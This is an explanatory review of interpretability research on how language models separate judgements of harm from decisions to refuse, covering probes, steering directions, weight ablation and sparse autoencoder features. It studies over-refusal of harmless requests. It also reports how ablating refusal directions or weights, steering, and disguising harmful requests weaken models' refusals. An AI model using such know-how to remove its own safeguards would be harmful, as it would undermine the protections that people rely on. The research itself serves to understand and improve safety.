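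The best layer for a probe depends on how hard it is to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In Balani and Panda's experiment on Qwen, layer 13 of 28 was best when the harmless prompts were unrelated to the harmful ones, and layer 23 was best when they came from XSTest. In Aya Expanse, the corresponding layers were 3 and 20 of 32. Simple cues are available in early layers, but telling similar requests apart seems to take more processing. The self-harm probes did best in the last layers. Choosing a later layer does not make up for a poor choice of prompts, though. Wang and colleagues compared probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models, and all the probes missed more than half of the harmful prompts from a new source.

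### Information that a model may not use

Even a probe that passed all these controls would not show whether the model uses the information when it refuses. Tsatsos did not measure refusals, so his results leave this question open. In the model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 faded before it reached the output. The change that produced a refusal occurred later, along a different direction.

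In Olmo 3, the direction that Maruyama and Pace computed from the untrained network separated harmful from harmless prompts in much later versions of the model, with a high AUC. Steering the finished chat model along directions from the earliest versions did not reliably change its refusals. Directions from late in training did change them, and adding these directions raised refusals far more than subtracting them lowered refusals. Early and late directions could both separate the prompts, so steering was needed to show which ones affected refusals.

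## Separating the judgement of harm from the decision to refuse

A word such as "kill" may raise a model's estimate of harm or push the model directly towards refusal. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the judgement and the decision separately. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured them at different places in the prompt and paid special attention to requests that models handle wrongly.

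### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software adds a few tokens after every request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these marker tokens, which ends the prompt. Both tokens have access to the full request through attention. They chose these two positions after noticing that models refused far less often without the markers, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at the markers.

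They sorted direct requests, with no attempt to trick the model, into four groups. Two groups contained requests that the model handled correctly, by refusing a harmful one or answering a harmless one. The average activation of each of these groups served as a reference point. For any other request with activation x, a simple score shows which reference point is closer:

s = cos(x, refused harmful) − cos(x, answered harmless)

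A request with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the refused harmful group and 0.9 to the answered harmless group scores −0.2 (0.7 minus 0.9), so it is closer to the harmless group. The team used such scores to find which group each request that the model handled wrongly was closer to.

| Request | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
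| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |

At the end of the request, activations group by whether the request is harmful, but by the end of the prompt they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens. The last token of the request was the only one where, in every model, harmful requests the model accepted grouped with the harmful ones and harmless requests it refused grouped with the harmless ones.

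This pattern suggests that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. However, the team points out another explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The model may still be sorting requests by harm there, but it may have changed its estimate of a harmless request and wrongly grouped it with the harmful ones. Grouping can't rule this out, because a mistaken judgement and a decision to refuse would put the request in the same group.

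### The harmfulness direction

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests, at the last token of the request:

d = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction is only around 0.1, so the two directions are close to perpendicular.

How low this value is depends on how many dimensions the activations use. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√n. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has activations of 4,096 numbers. If they used all 4,096 dimensions, chance would give about 0.016, and 0.1 would be a small but real overlap. But activations at one token may vary mostly along a few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated only 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the token where four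 models commit to a reply, and with 10 dimensions chance would give about 0.32. In three models, the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement had cosines of 0.08 to 0.32 at that token, all within the range expected by chance.

Zhao and colleagues also took their two directions from different tokens, and even a single property could have a different direction at each token. The low cosine between the two directions is therefore only modest evidence that harm and refusal are separate.

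Fine-tuning provides better evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' behaviour changed but the harm signal at the end of the request hardly did. If the signal merely reflected the coming refusal, it should have weakened as the refusals disappeared. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A model may therefore represent several kinds of harm but refuse them all in much the same way.

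### The reply inversion task

Steering a model along either direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse should lead to opposite answers. The prompt describes what the user wants, such as making a cake, and then continues, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."

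Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake. If the harmfulness direction makes the model judge the request more harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If the refusal direction only makes the model produce words of refusal, the answer should stay "No". The examples the team gives match these predictions:

| What the user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
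|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Across many harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place.

The result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence because the same intervention makes the model refuse an ordinary request but reply "Certainly", a word that usually begins a helpful answer, when the question is added. A change in the model's estimate of harm explains both effects, while a direction that simply made either refusals or "Certainly" more likely would explain only one.

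The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. A reader of the team's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not refusing. A model that says "No" to the question about the cake has answered it correctly. The reader argued that if steering along the refusal direction leads to this answer, the direction has failed to produce a refusal and may be misnamed.

Zhao and colleagues replied that the prompt forces a choice between two words, and that the "refusal rate" they report for this task is the share of "No" answers. They said the "refusal direction" is named mainly for its function. In their view, it leads the model to produce words that mean refusal, and the context determines whether those words decline a request or answer a question. They added that without the forced choice, a steered model may ignore the question and decline to help, or it may still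 answer with something like "No".

This reply makes the terms clearer but leaves a problem with the test. The refusal direction seems to make "No" more likely in general, since adding it changes a correct "Certainly" to "No" in the bomb example. If so, the answer for the cake would stay "No" even if the model had come to regard the cake as harmful. A fairer test would let the model answer "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, and switch the letters in half the trials. Neither letter is a refusal, so a general push towards "No" would have little effect on the choice.

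### Harm or the vocabulary of harm

Even a perfect result on the reply inversion task would separate harm only from refusal, not from alarming words. The harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary, and the harmfulness direction may partly reflect this. If the direction mostly represented the presence of alarming words, and the model relied on such words to judge harm, adding it to the cake question would still change the answer to "Certainly".

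The requests that models wrongly refuse tell us more about the effect of individual words, because many of them contain words such as "kill" or "shoot". If activations at the end of the request tracked these words, such requests should group with the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found them closer to the harmless ones, as we would expect if the activations reflected the context of the words.

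The strength of this evidence depends on the requests used. A refused harmless request may contain one alarming word where a typical harmful request contains three, so a method that only counts alarming words could also place it nearer the harmless group. We could rule this out only if the words in the refused harmless requests matched those in the harmful requests.

A simpler difference, in punctuation, could produce the whole pattern at the end of the request. Suppose that most harmful instructions in a collection end in a word, with no full stop, while most harmless ones end in punctuation. A direction computed at the last token could then partly distinguish words from punctuation. If over-refused requests are mostly questions ending in a question mark, they would group with harmless instructions for that reason alone. Harmful requests that the model answers would still group with other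 harmful requests if they also ended in a word. Punctuation would not explain, however, why steering changes the model's answers about harm.

### A version with matched words

A better experiment would compute the harmfulness direction from a two-by-two design that crosses harm (h) with alarming wording (w). Let μ(h, w) be the average activation for one cell. As with refusal rates, harm and wording then have separate effects, which here are directions:

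harm direction = ½ [μ(1,1) − μ(0,1)] + ½ [μ(1,0) − μ(0,0)]

word direction = ½ [μ(1,1) − μ(1,0)] + ½ [μ(0,1) − μ(0,0)]

The harm direction and the word direction add up to μ(1,1) − μ(0,0), the direction we get by comparing alarming harmful requests with plain harmless ones. For example, suppose the four averages are (0, 0) for plain harmless requests, (3, 0) for alarming harmless ones, (0, 2) for plain harmful ones and (3, 2) for alarming harmful ones. The harm direction is then (0, 2) and the word direction is (3, 0). The usual comparison gives (3, 2), so steering along it would add more of the word signal than the harm signal.

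Every prompt should also end the same way. Researchers could add a short closing sentence such as "Please explain." to each one, which would make the last token identical without changing the request. As with other paired prompts, independent ratings of harm would guard against changes in meaning.

The experiment would then steer plain harmless requests along the word direction and measure how often the model refuses. It would also measure whether the model judges the request harmful, using the answers "A" and "B", because refusals alone cannot distinguish some explanations.

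| Refusals | Judgement of harm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Changes to harmful | Alarming words raise the model's estimate of harm |
| Rise | Stays harmless | Alarming words push the model directly towards refusal |
| No change | Changes to harmful | The words affect the judgement, but refusal does not depend on it here |
| No change | Stays harmless | The model represents the words but uses them for neither |

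For comparison, steering along the harm direction should increase both refusals and judgements of harm if the model has a harm concept and uses it, even though this direction contains no average difference in wording. Steering along random directions that disturb the model to a similar degree would show whether the effects are specific. The same test could use the direction that Zhang and colleagues derived from appended words.

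Kwon carried out part of this design, with 120 prompts in each cell. Kwon took the harmful prompts from a single collection and divided them by whether they contained a word from a list of alarming terms. The harmless prompts with alarming wording were XSTest's safe prompts, and those without it came from Alpaca. In a statistical model of the refusals, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 and alarming wording by about 9. In the middle layers, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with a direction for harmful content and 0.13 with a direction for surface wording.

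Both results favour harm over wording as the explanation, but the prompts were not matched. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, so the direction for harmful content may also include differences in phrasing and topic. The design counts a prompt as plain if it contains no listed word, so a plain prompt may still contain alarming phrases, such as a wish to "destroy" someone's car. Any alarming phrase the list misses adds to the apparent effect of harm.

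### Over-refusals that depend on the task

If a model estimates harm separately from deciding whether to refuse, wrong refusals may arise differently from correct ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared the two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. In the over-refusals they studied, the user asks for a harmless operation on a sensitive text, such as translating a question about killing someone.

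The team computed a direction for each kind of refusal from the same group of answered harmless prompts:

warranted refusal = μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmless, answered)

over-refusal = μ(harmless, refused) − μ(harmless, answered)

One direction captured 79.7 per cent of the variation among the warranted refusal directions for different tasks. Over-refusal directions differed from task to task, and describing the activations took more dimensions. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the general direction for warranted refusals.

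Some of this overlap comes from subtracting the same average twice. If the averages of all three groups are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions that start at the answered prompts' average have a cosine of 0.5. So a cosine of 0.41 doesn't show that the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

Steering gave more direct evidence of a difference. Removing the general refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55 to 25 per cent, but it also reduced warranted refusals from 65 to 20 per cent. A method that adjusts the activations differently for each task was more precise. It eliminated over-refusals, but still reduced warranted refusals by more than half, to 30 per cent.

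The main comparison uses only 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. The other harmless tasks produced none, so the claim that directions vary by task depends heavily on those two, although Maskey and colleagues report similar clustering in an extended set. A probe could tell over-refusals and refusals of harmful requests apart almost perfectly from the first layer on. The team warns that this may only reflect differences in vocabulary and source, because direct harmful requests use different words from requests to translate or analyse a text.

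Maskey and colleagues found that in the middle layers, over-refused prompts stayed among the answered prompts for the same task, even at the final token. But Zhao and colleagues found that over-refused requests were closer to refused harmful ones by that token. The tasks may explain the difference. Translation prompts all begin in much the same way and share a purpose, so the task could dominate the distances between activations and hide a smaller shift towards refusal. Researchers could check this by subtracting each task's average activation before comparing the groups.

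### Grammar can change refusal without changing the harm signal

A request can keep its meaning while its grammar changes, for example from a command to a question. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that such changes substantially affected how often the models refused harmful requests. Every model was less reliable with some other grammatical forms than with commands. If refusals depended only on harm, they would not vary with grammar.

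The team then tested whether the models failed to recognise harm in the less familiar forms. They trained a probe on commands, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related subjects, and held out 30 per cent of the requests for testing. The probe compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. It was right about 70 per cent of the time on the held-out commands. It was right about as often when the same requests appeared in seven other grammatical forms, so the harm signal stayed about the same even though refusal changed with the grammar.

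This supports a separation between judgement and decision, but a probe that detected the important words would be just as stable, because a grammatical change leaves most of them in place. With chance at 50 per cent, a score of 70 means that the probe misses much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The modest accuracy may be due to the use of related harmless requests, which make the test harder than a comparison with unrelated instructions. Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands and answered 75 of the 100 harmless ones, so it handled 87.5 per cent of the 200 correctly. Its refusals seem to depend on information that a probe of this kind does not capture.

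Klerings and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that responds to grammar. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler components, and found a component in Gemma 2 2B that is more active for commands. Strengthening it in requests with other grammatical forms had these effects:

| Requests that the model had answered | Share that the model now refused |
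|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% |
| Harmless but on related subjects | 49–66%, depending on the form |
| Harmful, with random components strengthened instead | 18% on average |

The effect was larger for harmful requests, which suggests that harm and grammatical form both contribute to a refusal. Weakening the component in harmful commands led to harmful answers in only 8 per cent of cases, so the harm signal could usually sustain the refusal. Commands about everyday matters did not cause refusals. A command seems to make a refusal more likely when the content already sounds harmful.

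The problem probably comes from training data. In three open collections used to train assistants, 59 to 87 per cent of user prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. When the team trained a model on safety examples with varied grammar, its failure rate on the grammatical form it had handled worst fell from 85 to 8 per cent. But its failure rate on commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent, perhaps because this training set contained fewer harmful commands. Both changes suggest that the link between recognising harm and refusing depends on the grammatical forms in which a model was trained to refuse.

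### Separate weights for recognising and producing harm

Researchers can also look for separate abilities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied four abilities: producing harmful content, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm. For each ability, they estimated how much setting each weight to zero would disrupt suitable replies. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that matter for ordinary tasks, and tested the other abilities.

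Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced the models' ability to produce harmful content. The models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain their risks. Impairing refusal likewise left the ability to produce harmful content intact. The sets of weights for these four abilities were largely separate.

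These results agree with the separation that Zhao and colleagues found in activations. A model can lose much of its ability to refuse and still tell that a request is harmful. But detecting harm takes a short verdict, explaining it takes a paragraph of argument, and a refusal often starts with a stock phrase, so some of the weights may matter for these formats rather than for harm. For comparison, the team found substantial overlap between the weights for producing different kinds of harmful content, such as malware and instructions for violence, but those replies also resemble each other in format.

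Removing the weights for producing harmful content also made the models more cautious, and they refused some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. They sometimes refused even to explain or detect harm, so Orgad and colleagues had to prevent refusals before they could measure these abilities. They note that the weights they removed are necessary for a behaviour but are not its whole mechanism. Two abilities could therefore each need different weights and still use the same representation of harm.

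### Reducing over-refusal while keeping warranted refusals

If over-refusal and warranted refusal depend on different signals, steering should be able to reduce the first without changing the second. Goyal and Daumé tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, using five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they checked whether the model refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, kept its general abilities, and still refused harmful requests.

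One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, tries to separate the two signals directly. It computes a false-refusal direction f, from ordinary harmless requests to harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a true-refusal direction t, from ordinary harmless requests to harmful ones. It then removes from f the part that lies along t:

f′ = f − (f · t̂)t̂

where t̂ is t scaled to length 1. If f is (3, 4) and t̂ is (1, 0), then f′ is (0, 4). The method ablates f′ while the model runs. Because f′ is perpendicular to t, the ablation doesn't change an activation's projection onto t at that point in the model.

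With this method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 per cent of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, up from 43 per cent. Its safety score on plainly stated harmful requests, as judged by a separate model, fell only from 97 to 94 per cent. So over-refusal must depend partly on something other than the difference between harmful and ordinary harmless requests, unless later layers changed the projection onto t. Answering every OR-Bench prompt is not entirely desirable, since a careful model might decline a few of the debatable ones.

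Most of the other methods also reduced over-refusal and largely preserved warranted refusals of plainly stated requests. The exceptions were in Llama 3.1 8B, where one method reduced these warranted refusals by 10 percentage points, and in a smaller Llama model, where three methods reduced them by 7 to 8 points.

The separation did not hold when the harmful requests were disguised. Safety on these requests fell by 5 to 30 points with every method in every model, even when the steering was designed to preserve warranted refusals. At the last token of the prompt, the activations for disguised harmful requests were much closer to those for harmless requests. Steering that made a model more willing to answer apparently harmless requests therefore also affected the disguised ones.

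Goyal and Daumé conclude that the representations of harmful and harmless requests are not cleanly separate under such conditions. But they examined the last token of the prompt, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations mainly reflect the coming reply. For some disguised requests, Zhao and colleagues found a weak refusal signal there but a strong harm signal at the end of the request itself. The steered models may therefore still have represented harmful requests as harmful when they answered them. Researchers would need to measure the harm signal at the end of the request in the same models to find out.

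## Sparse autoencoder features that take part in refusals

A direction computed by subtracting averages combines everything that differs between two groups of prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to separate these differences. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from general text without labels for harm or refusal, so researchers don't have to choose two groups of prompts to compare beforehand. Researchers can see which features are active on each token of a prompt and change them individually.

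### Training a sparse autoencoder

The first half of the network, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list z with one number per feature. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the vector dᵢ of one feature. The rebuilt activation ĥ is therefore the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its activation zᵢ, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise the following quantity over a large number of activations:

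‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more features than the activation has numbers could rebuild the activation in endless ways, most of them meaningless. Some versions instead set a fixed limit on how many entries can be nonzero. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an SAE that represents each activation of Qwen3-1.7B, a list of 2,048 numbers, with 50 of 32,768 features.

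As a toy example, take an activation with two numbers, one for violent vocabulary and one for harm. The dictionary has three features, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request in violent words has the activation (3, 4), and the encoder computes

feature 1: 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes 0

feature 2: −2 × 3 + 4 = −2, which becomes 0

feature 3: 2 × 3 + 1.5 × 4 − 7 = 5

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction. Activating features 1 and 2 at 3 and 4 would also be exact, but those activations add up to 7 instead of 5, so feature 3 incurs a smaller penalty. For a harmful request in plain words, at (0, 4), the same encoder activates only feature 2. An SAE can therefore combine vocabulary and harm in one feature if they usually occur together in its training text, even though researchers want to separate them.

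Real reconstructions are also incomplete. Kazei's SAE accounts for about half of the variation in the activations he studied, and an analysis of its features misses whatever is in the other half.

### Labels and causal effects

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public database, labels features this way. Researchers may also check which output words the feature directly makes more likely. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because a feature may be active without affecting the reply.

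Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from the AI company Anthropic. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, two features with similar labels were active on the same word. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes that web designers use for green.

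The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one per group affected the reply to a given prompt. They asked a language model to rank the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means that the model always put the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the passages on which each feature was most active. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also told which later features each candidate influences. Ten groups is a small test, and the team chose them because the features were hard to tell apart, but the result shows that a feature's label may be a poor guide to its effect.

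Researchers measure the effect by ablating the feature while the model runs. For a set S of features, they subtract each feature's contribution:

h′ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the features in S

This doesn't change the other features or the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the toy example, ablating feature 3 changes (3, 4) to (0, 0). This removes both the vocabulary signal and the harm signal, so even a clear causal effect would not show which one mattered.

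Ablating thousands of features one at a time is slow, so many studies first estimate the effects. Let m be a measure of refusal, such as the probability that the reply begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The estimated change in m from ablating feature i is

−zᵢ × ∂m/∂zᵢ

A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every feature at once. Researchers then ablate the most promising ones to check.

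### From words to harmful requests to refusals

Features can also affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show these effects for a single prompt. The method replaces the small networks inside a model's layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a network's output from its input. Each arrow in the graph shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the next word of the reply.

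Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In the graph for "How do I make a bomb?", the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Features for harmful requests in general follow, and then refusal features that raise the probability of "I", Haiku's usual first word in a refusal.

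Studies of refusal have found features at several points in such a chain. Word features are active on particular words in the request, harmful-request features are active on many kinds of harmful request, and opening features make the first words of a refusal more likely. The table shows how an ideal feature of each kind would behave.

| | Word feature | Harmful-request feature | Opening feature |
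|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is active | On the word | At or just after the end of the request | Just before the reply and during a refusal |
| Harmless request with an alarming word, answered | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Harmful request in mild words, refused | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Harmful request, answered | Depends on the words | Active if the model recognises the harm | Inactive |
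| Incomplete request, refused | Inactive | Inactive | Active if the refusal starts the same way |

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for specific dangers feed the general harmful-request features across many prompts. The specific features, such as one for hidden "backdoors" in software, are active mostly in ordinary documents, while the general ones are active mostly in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Anthropic also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining-style text. This suggests that a model learns about many separate harms from general text, and later training as an assistant connects them to a shared representation of harmful requests.

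A general feature of this kind is a better candidate for a harm concept than any word feature. Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it will advertise either product alone. This also suggests that it can recognise harm that no single word reveals. However, attribution graphs describe a replacement for the model. Anthropic also presented cases where the method had revealed something interesting, while in many others it gave no satisfactory explanation.

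### Features selected from refusals

The kind of features researchers find depends largely on how they select them. Training shapes each activation to help predict the next token, so while a model is writing "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", its activations must carry information about the wording of refusals. A feature for "bomb" may have been active many tokens earlier and be inactive by then, even if it triggered the refusal. Researchers who search the refusal's tokens will therefore tend to find opening features and others related to wording.

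O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in this way. They selected the features that were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, fewer than 100 of 24,576, and tested the effect of amplifying them. Moderately amplifying the most effective feature raised refusals of harmful prompts in one collection from 58 to 91 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6 to 41 per cent and lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 69 to 59 per cent.

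These effects do not show what the feature represents, because amplifying a feature that represents harmful requests should also make the model refuse harmless prompts. But the search could not have found a feature that is active only on the request.

Choosing features from the token just before the reply creates a similar bias. Joad and colleagues did this for the 11 sorts of refusal from which they had computed directions, using SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They scored each feature by

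share of refused prompts on which it is active − share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active

A feature that is active on 90 per cent of refused prompts and 15 per cent of answered ones scores 0.75. The team kept the ten highest-scoring features for each type of refusal. A few features recurred across the different types, but many appeared in only one or a few. These more specific features matched particular styles or subjects, such as terse "I don't understand" replies or legal disclaimers.

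The shared core helps explain why steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on refusals. Directions rebuilt from the selected features alone had average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

Many of the core features have labels such as "harmful requests" or "prohibited content", but they also recur in refusals of requests that are merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The labels of several features depended on the prompts, so that the same feature seemed to concern harm in one collection and the model's limitations in another. Such features are more likely to track the coming refusal than harm. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the token they chose captures the model's commitment to a reply and can miss earlier features that respond to the request.

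### A feature that writes the first word

In November 2026, Kazei traced the effect of an opening feature in detail, using refusals that had nothing to do with harm. He asked Qwen3-1.7B factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

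He ranked the features in three ways: by how strongly the SAE activated them when given the refusal direction, by how closely their vectors matched that direction, and by how much more active they were before refusals than before wrong answers. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three rankings. It was active before every refusal and before 49 per cent of the wrong answers. The words it directly promotes are versions of "as" in English and Chinese.

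Kazei then added this feature's vector to the activation before the reply, on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. An addition less than half as long as a typical activation changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening on all 30, but only about a third of the replies were refusals. The others began with "As of" and gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. The feature therefore seems to affect the reply only through the first word.

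Another feature, associated with apologies, was active before 97 per cent of the refusals. Adding its vector at strengths that had been enough for the first feature never produced an apology. A label related to refusal and activity before nearly all refusals therefore do not show that a feature causes them.

The result concerns one small model and refusals due to missing knowledge. Kazei did not test whether refusals of harmful requests work the same way. The result does show a problem with measuring refusal by the first word, as many studies of harmful requests do. An intervention can change that word completely and still leave most of the answers in place.

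### Features that act before the refusal

Finding the features that lead to a refusal requires looking earlier in the model or prompt. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, calculating how small changes to early activations would affect it. They used three harmless requests that the model answers but comes close to refusing. For a request about hugging a person, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, a feature for infectious disease could trigger a refusal. Infectious disease is a topic rather than a harm, so this result fits a model that moves towards refusal because of a request's subject.

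In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether features for particular harms activate a separate set of refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the ten features in each layer whose vectors were closest to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 across all layers with the largest estimated effect on the probability of "I". They classed the features common to all seven categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features.

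The team then suppressed the harm features and measured how strongly the refusal features activated on the marker tokens after the request. As a control, they suppressed random feature sets 100 times as large.

| Effect of suppressing | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm features: fall in activation of refusal features | 48% | 51% |
| Random features: fall in activation of refusal features | 5% | 19% |
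| Harm features: fall in probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Random features: fall in probability of "I" | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the first group influences the second. The meaning of each group is less certain, because the team named the groups after how it sorted the features. A feature for harmful requests in general should be active in all seven categories, so it would count as a refusal feature. A feature for the word "bomb" would be active in only some categories, so it would count as a harm feature. What Yeo and colleagues describe as harm leading to refusal could therefore partly be features for words influencing features for harm.

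The intervention was also stronger than an ablation. It pushed the features' activations below zero, which never happens naturally, so it may exaggerate their usual influence. The SAEs had also learned their dictionaries from base models. Yeo and colleagues checked that the SAEs still worked on the chat models, but the dictionaries could lack features that arise only in safety training.

The same study provides some evidence that the refusal features can become much less active while the harm features change little. The team compared plain harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions, which they answered. In Llama, the refusal features were 40 per cent less active on the disguised versions, but the harm features were only 10 per cent less active. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In Gemma,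 the refusal features were 73 per cent less active and the harm features 49 per cent less active, so the disguise seems to have affected both.

### Features that compensate for one another

Ablating a feature may not reveal its role if another feature takes over that role. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found many cases of this in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful prompt, they began with features close to the refusal direction and looked for a smaller set whose ablation stopped the refusal. They tested features in random blocks of five and kept a block only if it substantially changed the probability of "I". To reduce the influence of chance, they repeated the search three times and kept only the features found every time.

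Across 861 prompts, the search left 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Some had labels related to harm or violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation. The labels may be poor, or the features may represent general grammatical structure that refusals also use. The search could favour grammatical features, because it keeps any feature that helps produce the word "I".

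Many of the selected features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, had zero activation on the prompts for which they seemed necessary. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, but when the team left these features out, the ablation changed 12 per cent of refusals instead of 33 per cent in Gemma, and 43 per cent instead of 70 per cent in Llama. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features causes some inactive ones to switch on and restore the refusal. The third stage of their search, which looked for interactions between features, raised the totals to 2,702 in Gemma and 556 in Llama.

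A feature may have contributed to a refusal even if ablating it leaves the refusal unchanged. Failing to find a single feature whose removal stops refusals of harmful requests is also weak evidence against a harm concept, because the concept could be spread over several features that compensate for one another.

A later experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the model represents harm in this more distributed way. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave it 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When a statement that the user intended harm came before each question, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, although an internal feature for the correct answer usually remained more active on the right option.

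The team traced the errors to reduced attention to the correct answer. Features for harmful phrases caused this reduction together with a feature that is normally active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93 per cent, but suppressing the harm feature that Goel and colleagues had identified on the correct answer did not reliably help. They suggest that the model may combine signs of harm from many features and layers before those signs reach the refusal feature. They describe the result as preliminary, and part of the interaction involved information that their dictionary did not capture. The features for harmful phrases could still depend on particular words, since every statement of harmful intent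 had to describe the harm.

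## Testing whether a feature follows a word or a meaning

A feature with a label such as "dangerous activity" may be active only on certain words. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, described features for dangerous or criminal content, some of which contributed to the model's refusals. The evidence for each label came from steering and from the passages on which the feature was most active. But people who write about crime use the words for it, so these passages would look much the same whether the feature tracked the words or the subject. Steering doesn't distinguish the two either, because amplifying a word detector can also make a model write about the word's subject.

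*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses features to monitor text for unsafe content as it appears. It presents its selected features as more than "generic keyword triggers" because they pick out categories such as violence accurately and are active mainly on the risky part of a text. A feature that detects only a keyword could also do both. Suppose a word occurs in 60 of 100 violent passages and in 2 of 100 others. A feature for that word would flag 62 passages, and 97 per cent of them would be violent. A better test needs texts that contain only the word or only the meaning.

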